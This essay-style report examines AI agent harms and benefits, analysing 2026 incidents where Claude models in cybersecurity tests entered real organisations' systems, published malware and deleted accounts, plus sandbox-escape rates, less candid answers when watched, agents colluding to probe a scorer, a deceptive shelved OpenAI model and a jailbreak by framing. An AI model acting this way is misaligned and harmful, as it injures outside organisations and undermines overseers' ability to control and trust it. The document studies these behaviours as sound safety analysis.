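The most troubling evidence comes from 2026, when models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of real organisations. The testers had asked them to attack only fictional targets. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all in exercises from the same outside supplier. In each exercise, a Claude model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

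| Model | What it did to real systems | How the incident ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's information | It ran out of computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Entered one unrelated system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
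| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |

The damage seems to have been limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new software to check it, and the public repository removed the software within an hour. But the models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. A less capable but equally incautious model would probably have failed to get in anywhere.

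#### Misconfiguration

Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if the supplier's test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. When it published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, the company still regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

The Opus 4.6 case fits that description best. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit. A second configuration error stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times and, between attempts, looked for other ways to finish.

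Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a configuration error can't explain. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 such actions in its cyber tests, including attempts to create false online identities. Most were by Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cutting off internet access removes an opportunity for such actions, but it doesn't change how a model behaves when it has access.

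#### Recklessness

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. To test how well the evidence supported this, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the session in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled only 1% of its observations as coming from real systems.

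They then replayed the session from just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

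Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had given it, it always said that nobody had. In replays, it continued to interact with the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. This looks more like a failure to check the target than disregard for a warning.

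In another experiment, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. If the pattern holds more generally, longer tasks add more steps at which something can go wrong and also make each later step riskier, because the agent's own work weakens the effect of the instructions it started with.

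#### Intent

Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal other than finishing the exercise. They did not try to hide their actions, and they did not work together. The harm was a by-product of their persistence, so the misalignment was more in their methods than in their goals.

There is stronger evidence that the models meant no harm than that they were candid. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. Studies of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that it sometimes sounded more certain than it was.

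Some of this behaviour may be easy to prevent. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had gone down. The model did decide to stop in the original run, but in replays from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

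In an OpenAI test in July, the agents did coordinate. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had built, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that was scoring them. Although these agents weren't aiming to damage Hugging Face either, 700 agents with the same narrow aim can do more harm than one.

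### Does alignment improve along with capability?

After the incidents, Anthropic built two simulated tests to compare its models. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving someone. The other used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in.

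| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sandbox escapes mostly declined in newer models, but harmful actions in the hacking exercise did not. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the table, did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6, so a model's capability doesn't determine how it will behave.

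The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, since the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. However, Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded the same thing on the real internet, so the correct guesses in the test are only limited reassurance.

Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs, down from 82% for Mythos 5. If people placed the new model in such situations about two and a half times as often, the number of harmful runs would be the same as before. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger, so its use could grow much more before the added driving cancelled out the safety gain.

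#### Why Mythos 5 was worse

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause, but it regrets its choice of which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. One version was trained with exercises that included a legitimate obstacle, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these exercises and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time.

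Later experiments suggest that the exercises helped. Researchers scored models from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, such as explaining away a rule that stood in the way. A version of Mythos 5 that received a wider range of alignment exercises from the middle of training onwards averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Developers can improve alignment without giving up capability, but this takes effort, and users may not appreciate the result. An agent that keeps trying and rarely interrupts is pleasant to work with, but the same persistence can lead it to bypass an obstacle it should respect.

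#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar trade-off in September 2026 and made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could carry out more complex tasks with less help. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

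Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a model the company shelved had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting what it had done. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

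The case is clear evidence that a model can become more capable and less well aligned at the same time. It is also evidence that a developer can notice this and withhold the model from the public, so that users avoid the harm but lose some benefit for a while. But withholding a model doesn't protect outsiders from harm during testing. The break-ins happened while companies were testing models, several of them before release.

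#### Which kind of safety?

A newer model can be safer in one respect and less safe in another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Jailbreak resistance protects against misuse, but it is weak evidence about whether a model will exceed its instructions when its user is honest, which is where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

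Safety benchmarks can obscure this distinction. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with their general capability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A test of whether a model gives true answers, for instance, partly measures how much it knows. The models in that study are now obsolete, but the finding still matters for claims that newer agents are safer, because those agents may make fewer mistakes from ignorance without being any less prone to misconduct that comes from persistence.

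Oversight is also becoming harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are taking a test, as Bengio and colleagues report.

### Why better driving is a special case

A car that drives better is no heavier or faster than before. Its worst crash stays about as bad, so fewer crashes mean less harm. An agent that gets better at computer work can enter systems that used to keep it out, and a reckless decision that would once have had no effect can now hurt a company on the other side of the world. Greater capability means fewer mistakes for both the car and the agent, but it increases the harm a mistake can do mainly for the agent.

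Driving also has a convenient measure of exposure in miles driven. Waymo can report crashes per mile because it publishes its mileage. Other driverless-car companies don't publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. For software agents, there is no standard count of tasks. If reported incidents double while the number of tasks grows tenfold, each task has become 80% less likely to cause a reported incident, but someone who sees only the reports could conclude that agents have become more dangerous.

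Anthropic's search for further incidents comes closest to such a count. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models at work, mostly from testing and training, and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. In most of those records, though, the model had no access to outside systems or no reason to exceed its limits. When Anthropic simulated a situation in which its models had both the access and a reason, they took severely harmful actions in 12% to 82% of runs. The behaviour is rare overall because the conditions that provoke it are rare, and every new permission people give agents makes those conditions more common.

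## Do harms arrive before benefits, and can policy change the order?

To benefit from a new agent, a company has to buy it, connect it to its systems, train staff and change procedures that assume a person does the work. A criminal with the same agent may need little more than a list of targets. The adaptation lag is the time between a capability becoming available and society using it well or protecting itself against it. If attackers adapt faster than everyone else, a new capability can do more harm than good for a while, even if it is very valuable in the long run.

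Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers learn to use a new capability two months after its release and cause 10 units of harm a month until defences stop them in month 24. Companies gain 50 units of benefit a month from month 18 onward. After 18 months, the capability has caused 160 units of harm and no benefit. Total benefit catches up with total harm at month 22. After ten years, benefits add up to 5,100 units and harms to 220.

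The harmful period ends in this example because the capability arrives only once. If a similar capability arrived every six months, three or four would be in their harmful period at any time. If one arrived every three months, about seven would be. Benefits would also grow faster, but the increase would start 18 months later. Faster AI progress therefore increases harms first, unless society also adapts faster.

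### Criminals are slow too

Before AI, most attackers could not start quickly either. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) explains why there were far fewer attacks than vulnerable companies. Most stages of an attack needed a skilled person, skilled people could often make a comfortable living in software, and police sometimes caught those who chose crime. Crime could also pay badly. The 2017 WannaCry attack locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, but it brought in only about $250,000 in ransom.

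States have similar problems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the US security think tank CNAS, notes that cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so it is hard to time one to support an army.

Attackers also have to learn to use agents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The group built its own software around Anthropic's coding agent and tricked the model by presenting the work as security testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the agent made up some of its results, so people had to check them.

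An agent can supply the skilled labour that attackers lack, but it can't give a company the approvals it is waiting for. Murphy and Stone also expect agents to make arrest less likely, because investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the hours they work and the code they reuse.

Attempting a cyberattack with an AI model already costs little. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 NCSC finding that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, though no public model had yet completed the attack. If one attempt in ten succeeded, a break-in would cost about £650.

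It can also take fewer early adopters to start causing harm than to start producing benefits. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups take two years on average to adopt agents, but ten do so within a month. Those ten can already attack thousands of targets. By contrast, if ten of 1,000 companies adopt agents within a month, the other 990 gain almost nothing. Slow adoption by most criminals therefore limits the total amount of harm more than it delays the start of harm.

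### How many businesses use AI?

A better benchmark score leads to a benefit only if people use the model at work, they produce more or better output as a result, and that output makes somebody better off. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before.

Three sources measure AI adoption. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) collects surveys of people and companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

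| Group | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US individuals, May 2026 | Use of generative AI at work or in private life | 62% |
| US firms, winter 2025–26 | Use of AI in at least one business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | Use of AI in at least one business function | 32% |
| Firms in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Active use of AI, according to executives | 69% |

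NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that the two surveys of firms took place in the same months, so timing can't explain the gap between 18% and 69%. A more likely reason is that the Census survey represents all US businesses, most of which are small. In that survey, 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

AI use is often shallow. About a quarter of generative AI users, or roughly 16% of the population, use it every day. Among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Workers mainly use it to write, analyse documents and search for information, which means much of the use counted in these surveys is of information tools rather than agents.

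Firms do not expect a sudden change either. In the Stanford collection, executives in most of the seven countries surveyed between May and July 2026 forecast that their use of generative AI would fall.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better, but this may be because well-run firms adopt it sooner.

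### Does AI-assisted work go faster?

METR has run trials in which experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, and chance decided whether they could use AI for each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report on a second trial that began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The results are easier to compare as the time needed for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

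| Trial | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 119 | 102–139 |
| Late 2025, ten programmers from the first trial | 82 | 62–109 |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 96 | 85–109 |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

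*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested whether the choice of tasks mattered. Programmers predicted how much AI would help before they knew whether they could use it. The estimated speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where they expected AI to save substantial time. Including the tasks that programmers held back from the experiment could have raised the average, but we can't tell by how much.

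A newer pilot comes closer to measuring the effect of greater capability because it compares two models with each other, rather than AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had an unusually clear measure of success, so the gain may be smaller in work where people disagree about what a good result is.

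Less technical work can also benefit. Allwork.Space cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. It adds that doing tasks faster does not automatically make a firm more productive, because approvals and handovers may take as long as before.

Economists disagree about whether gains from AI have reached national statistics. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes an annual index of AI progress, calls the economy-wide evidence early and mixed. Imas (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*) changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to US data, and now sees signs of a gain from AI in those data.

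### When more output doesn't help

Higher output can leave people no better off. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite legal services and scientific research as fields where competition can turn productivity gains into arms races. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file three times as many documents, each law firm is more productive, but the judge has more to read and the result may be no fairer.

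If agents make attacks cheaper and a hospital buys an AI security product to keep its risk at the old level, the product is valuable, but the hospital has spent money and is no safer than before. Anyone who counts that sale as a benefit of AI should also count the new threat as a harm.

The opposite error is possible too. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a doctor's letter may be much better off, even though no business has sold anything.

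### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the view that society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new methods, developing products, people deciding to use those products, and the slow spread of use through the economy. A better model can arrive in months, but air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

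In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it, so governments and companies have many chances to influence the outcome. They conclude that how fast capabilities improve matters less than many people think.

*AI as Normal Technology* warns against confusing access with use. OpenAI could give hundreds of millions of people a "thinking" model at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In slides with the same title, Narayanan cites figures showing that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

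Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* takes the opposite view, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. The 2026 figures support both positions. Use among individuals has risen quickly, to 62%, but 18% of firms use AI, mostly for a few functions, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Economic benefits depend more on how deeply people use AI than on how many have tried it.

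Harms can still arrive quickly when benefits are slow, however. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. VulnCheck's data, for example, show that attackers were using more flaws soon after publication in early 2026, when most firms were not using AI at all. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about misuse therefore rests on society's ability to build defences rather than on slow diffusion.

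Past experience is also a weaker guide if AI differs from earlier technologies in what it can do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow change can still be unprecedented. Slow early adoption is weak evidence about the size of the eventual change.

AI capabilities may also be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found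 most informative.

If the pace of AI progress has doubled and hospitals still take as long to change their systems, twice as many new capabilities will arrive during each change. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, society could have less time to prepare for each new threat.

### Organisations that stay behind

Many organisations would not be ready even if AI defences worked perfectly. Murphy and Stone call these organisations trailing-edge because they run old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, take the risk of attack seriously and can change their defences quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory that enough investment eventually favours defenders depends on defenders investing.

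The problem is common. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Even a two-week policy would have been too slow for BeyondTrust's customers, because attackers were using the flaw in its software within four days.

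Neglecting security may have been a reasonable risk while attacks were expensive. Suppose a skilled criminal needs $5,000 worth of labour to attack a small company and can expect to gain $1,000. A rational criminal would not attempt it. If an agent cuts the cost to $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's software is no weaker than before. Cheaper defence would help the company only if the company bought it.

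Knowing about a weakness may not be enough to prevent an attack, as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax shows. On March 6, the makers of a program Equifax used announced a serious flaw. Equifax began patching at once but missed one old system, and on May 13 attackers used it to start stealing data on about 148 million Americans. The company did not notice until July 30. It relied on employees to remember which software each system ran, though an audit years earlier had recommended tracking this automatically.

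An AI agent that listed every program on Equifax's network would probably have found the forgotten system, but Equifax had already failed to adopt simpler tools that could have done the same. This is why Murphy and Stone doubt that better defensive AI will soon protect organisations like it. Each has a different mix of old systems, so someone has to adapt the new tools to it and then pay to keep them running. CNAS adds that the most powerful AI may be too expensive for defenders to run across all their systems, while an attacker has to pay to run it only on the ones it chooses to attack.

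Some improvements reach these organisations anyway. A company that updates its web browser gets fixes for flaws that the browser's maker found with AI, even if nobody at the company has ever used an agent. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that the agent-led campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Ordinary precautions would have stopped many of these campaigns without defensive AI.

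Waiting for an attack before investing is still risky, because many companies may want help at the same time. Security experts are already scarce, and replacing old systems can take years. A company also doesn't bear the whole cost of a break-in, since its customers may lose money when criminals use their stolen details. Even a company that has calculated its own risk correctly will therefore spend less on security than would be best for society.

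### Can defence go first?

A common response to these problems is that the ratio of benefit to harm depends partly on what people develop first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger, a principle he called differential technological development. For example, a government could pay for better disease detection before anyone develops a tool that makes pathogens easier to design. Both might eventually exist either way, but society would be safer if detection came first.

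Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that make protection easier without concentrating power. His examples include air filtering, secure software and tools that help people judge what information to trust. Such defences could reduce harm from attacks by people, states or AI systems, and governments would not have to decide in advance who is dangerous.

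Software security provides some evidence that this can work. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automatic tools for finding flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems under test. The tools mainly strengthened defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the wider transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

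General-purpose agents are harder to fit into this plan, because the skills that repair code also help to attack it. Developers have more control over the tools they build around a model, as the BountyBench results suggest. CNAS thinks policy can influence the balance between attack and defence, and recommends public investment in AI research that favours cyber defence.

Defences may also not be ready in time, and the organisations that need them may not adopt them. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered the possibility that AI would advance too quickly for defensive technology alone to be enough. He suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. This would give people more time to prepare, but it would also stop many beneficial uses and require international cooperation that does not yet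 exist.

### Adaptation buffers

Even if dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, society can use the time before they do. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when the most advanced models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when a similar capability is widely available.

Toner's argument depends on the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falling quickly, even as the best models become more expensive to train. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep a particular capability from terrorists forever, governments would have to monitor ever more people and ordinary computers. Limiting who can train the most advanced models is more practical, because that still takes an enormous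 amount of hardware.

Toner suggests using the buffer to train infrastructure operators, build AI into defensive products, check orders for synthetic DNA and store protective equipment. Many of these measures involve no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as necessary alongside restrictions on what AI systems can do.

There are two ways to make a buffer longer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, or researchers can predict it earlier so that preparations start sooner. The following invented example assumes that attackers need one month to learn to use a capability, and that every defender starts preparing when it first appears:

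| Organisation | Months needed to prepare | Months exposed if attackers get access at once | Months exposed if they get access four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Small water company | 24 | 23 | 19 |

The delay fully protects the bank but cuts the water company's exposure by only about a sixth. An accurate forecast would help the water company more if it led the company to start a year earlier, which would cut its exposure from 23 months to 11 without any delay for attackers. But the forecast helps only if the company acts on it, and Equifax was breached despite years of warning.

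Toner recognises that a buffer may be too short. Progress could bring several threats at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous. She also limits her argument to misuse because she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Kapoor and Narayanan share her preference for adaptation and explain why governments neglect it. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, whereas restricting a few AI companies may need only a decision by the executive. They worry that such restrictions would have to become harsher as AI got cheaper, while giving a false sense of security. If a cheaper way of training models then made the restrictions ineffective, society would be less prepared than if it had invested in defence.

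### Early access for vetted defenders

Anthropic has tried to create a buffer by giving defenders more access than other users. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Security professionals have to apply for them. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and checking flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for a few organisations with permission to test safety systems.

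The company tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. Users without approval could not get past the first prompt on any of them. Defense Access blocked 46 tasks. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Vetting can therefore give some people the full capability while withholding it from others, but the test doesn't show how well the system keeps out an attacker who lies on the application or steals an approved user's password.

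The blocked tasks may have resembled attacks, so the blocks don't show that Defense Access hinders ordinary defensive work. But defenders sometimes need to carry out an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Defenders whose work falls between the tiers have to apply for more access or use another model, as Hugging Face did when Claude's safeguards stopped it from investigating a break-in.

Governments can impose much larger burdens. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The shutdown would not have affected attackers who were using other models.

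Open-weight models limit how long any of these schemes can work. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report how it compared with the leading closed models, which the testers ran without their usual safeguards:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Fully exploiting 41 flaws in software that runs code in web browsers | 0 | 20 on average |
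| Average progress in a 32-step simulated attack on a company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completing the whole simulated attack | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It was far behind at writing the most serious exploits, but it could sometimes complete an attack like the one Mythos Preview had completed a few months earlier. The time defenders have before publicly available models catch up therefore depends on the capability. Kapoor and Narayanan put the general gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. That is enough time for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but not for most hospitals to replace their old computers.

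Early access helps those hospitals only indirectly, by letting software makers find and fix flaws. If a hospital begins its own preparations only when the capability becomes public, delaying attackers by four months also delays those preparations by four months, and the hospital is exposed for just as long as before.

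## Can rare catastrophes outweigh widespread gains?

A hospital that prepares too late for a cyberattack can rebuild its systems afterwards, but recovery from an existential catastrophe would be impossible. Such an event kills everyone or does equally complete and permanent damage. If more capable agents add even a small chance of one, average benefits and harms may be a poor guide to whether the extra capability is worth having.

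Suppose a civilisation can take a gamble that has a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and a 10% chance of destroying it. Its average wealth after one gamble is 1.8 times what it started with, so the gamble looks attractive every time. After ten gambles, average wealth is about 357 times the starting amount, but the civilisation has only a 35% chance of still existing. After 50, the average is almost six trillion times the starting amount and the chance of survival is 0.5%. The average stays high because the few survivors are extremely rich, but nearly every civilisation that keeps gambling destroys itself.

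No single doubling of wealth is final in the same way, because a civilisation that turns down the gamble can usually get richer later by a safer route.

### Some gains last too

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that doing without advanced AI has its own risks, because AI could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He therefore rejects the assumption, made in the argument so far, that a civilisation is safe if it refuses to gamble. Preventing extinction would be a gain as permanent as the loss from extinction.

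Suppose that without better agents, a civilisation has a 20% chance of destroying itself this century. Better agents add a separate 5% risk but cut the original risk to 5%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to about 90% (95% of 95%), so the agents make the civilisation safer overall despite the risk they add. If the agents cut the original risk only to 16%, the chance of survival stays at about 80%, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

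But preventing one catastrophe doesn't prevent the next. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 years, however many disasters it has already stopped. To improve those odds, a gain must keep the annual risk down, as the eradication of smallpox did. So agents that stop a single attack are less valuable in the long run than agents that help people permanently prevent that kind of attack.

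### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

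Bostrom's main example is a different history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Even if the first scientists to discover the method had kept it secret, others would have found it, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

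The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

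- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
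|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb |
| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | The nuclear power that strikes first survives |
| 2b | Very many people benefit from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

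A Type 1 technology need not be easy to use if one success is enough to devastate civilisation. If a semi-skilled team of five could build one crude nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. Past survival is weak evidence either way, because a world that hasn't yet discovered a technology that destroys civilization by default looks the same whether or not such a technology is possible. More capable agents could speed up its discovery. They could also make a technology whose harms are now limited that destructive, by giving millions of people the skill to use what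 only a few experts can use today.

### How the danger grows with access

Suppose each person able to cause a disaster has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With n such people, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 0.1% for 1,000 people and 63% for a million.

Safeguards can change the risk of catastrophe in two ways. Police might have a 90% chance of detecting and stopping each attempt, independent of the others. Or every attacker might need the same ingredient from the same few suppliers, whose controls have a 90% chance of stopping every attacker and a 10% chance of stopping none.

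| People able to cause a disaster | No safeguards | Police stop 90% of attempts | Shared bottleneck with a 90% chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

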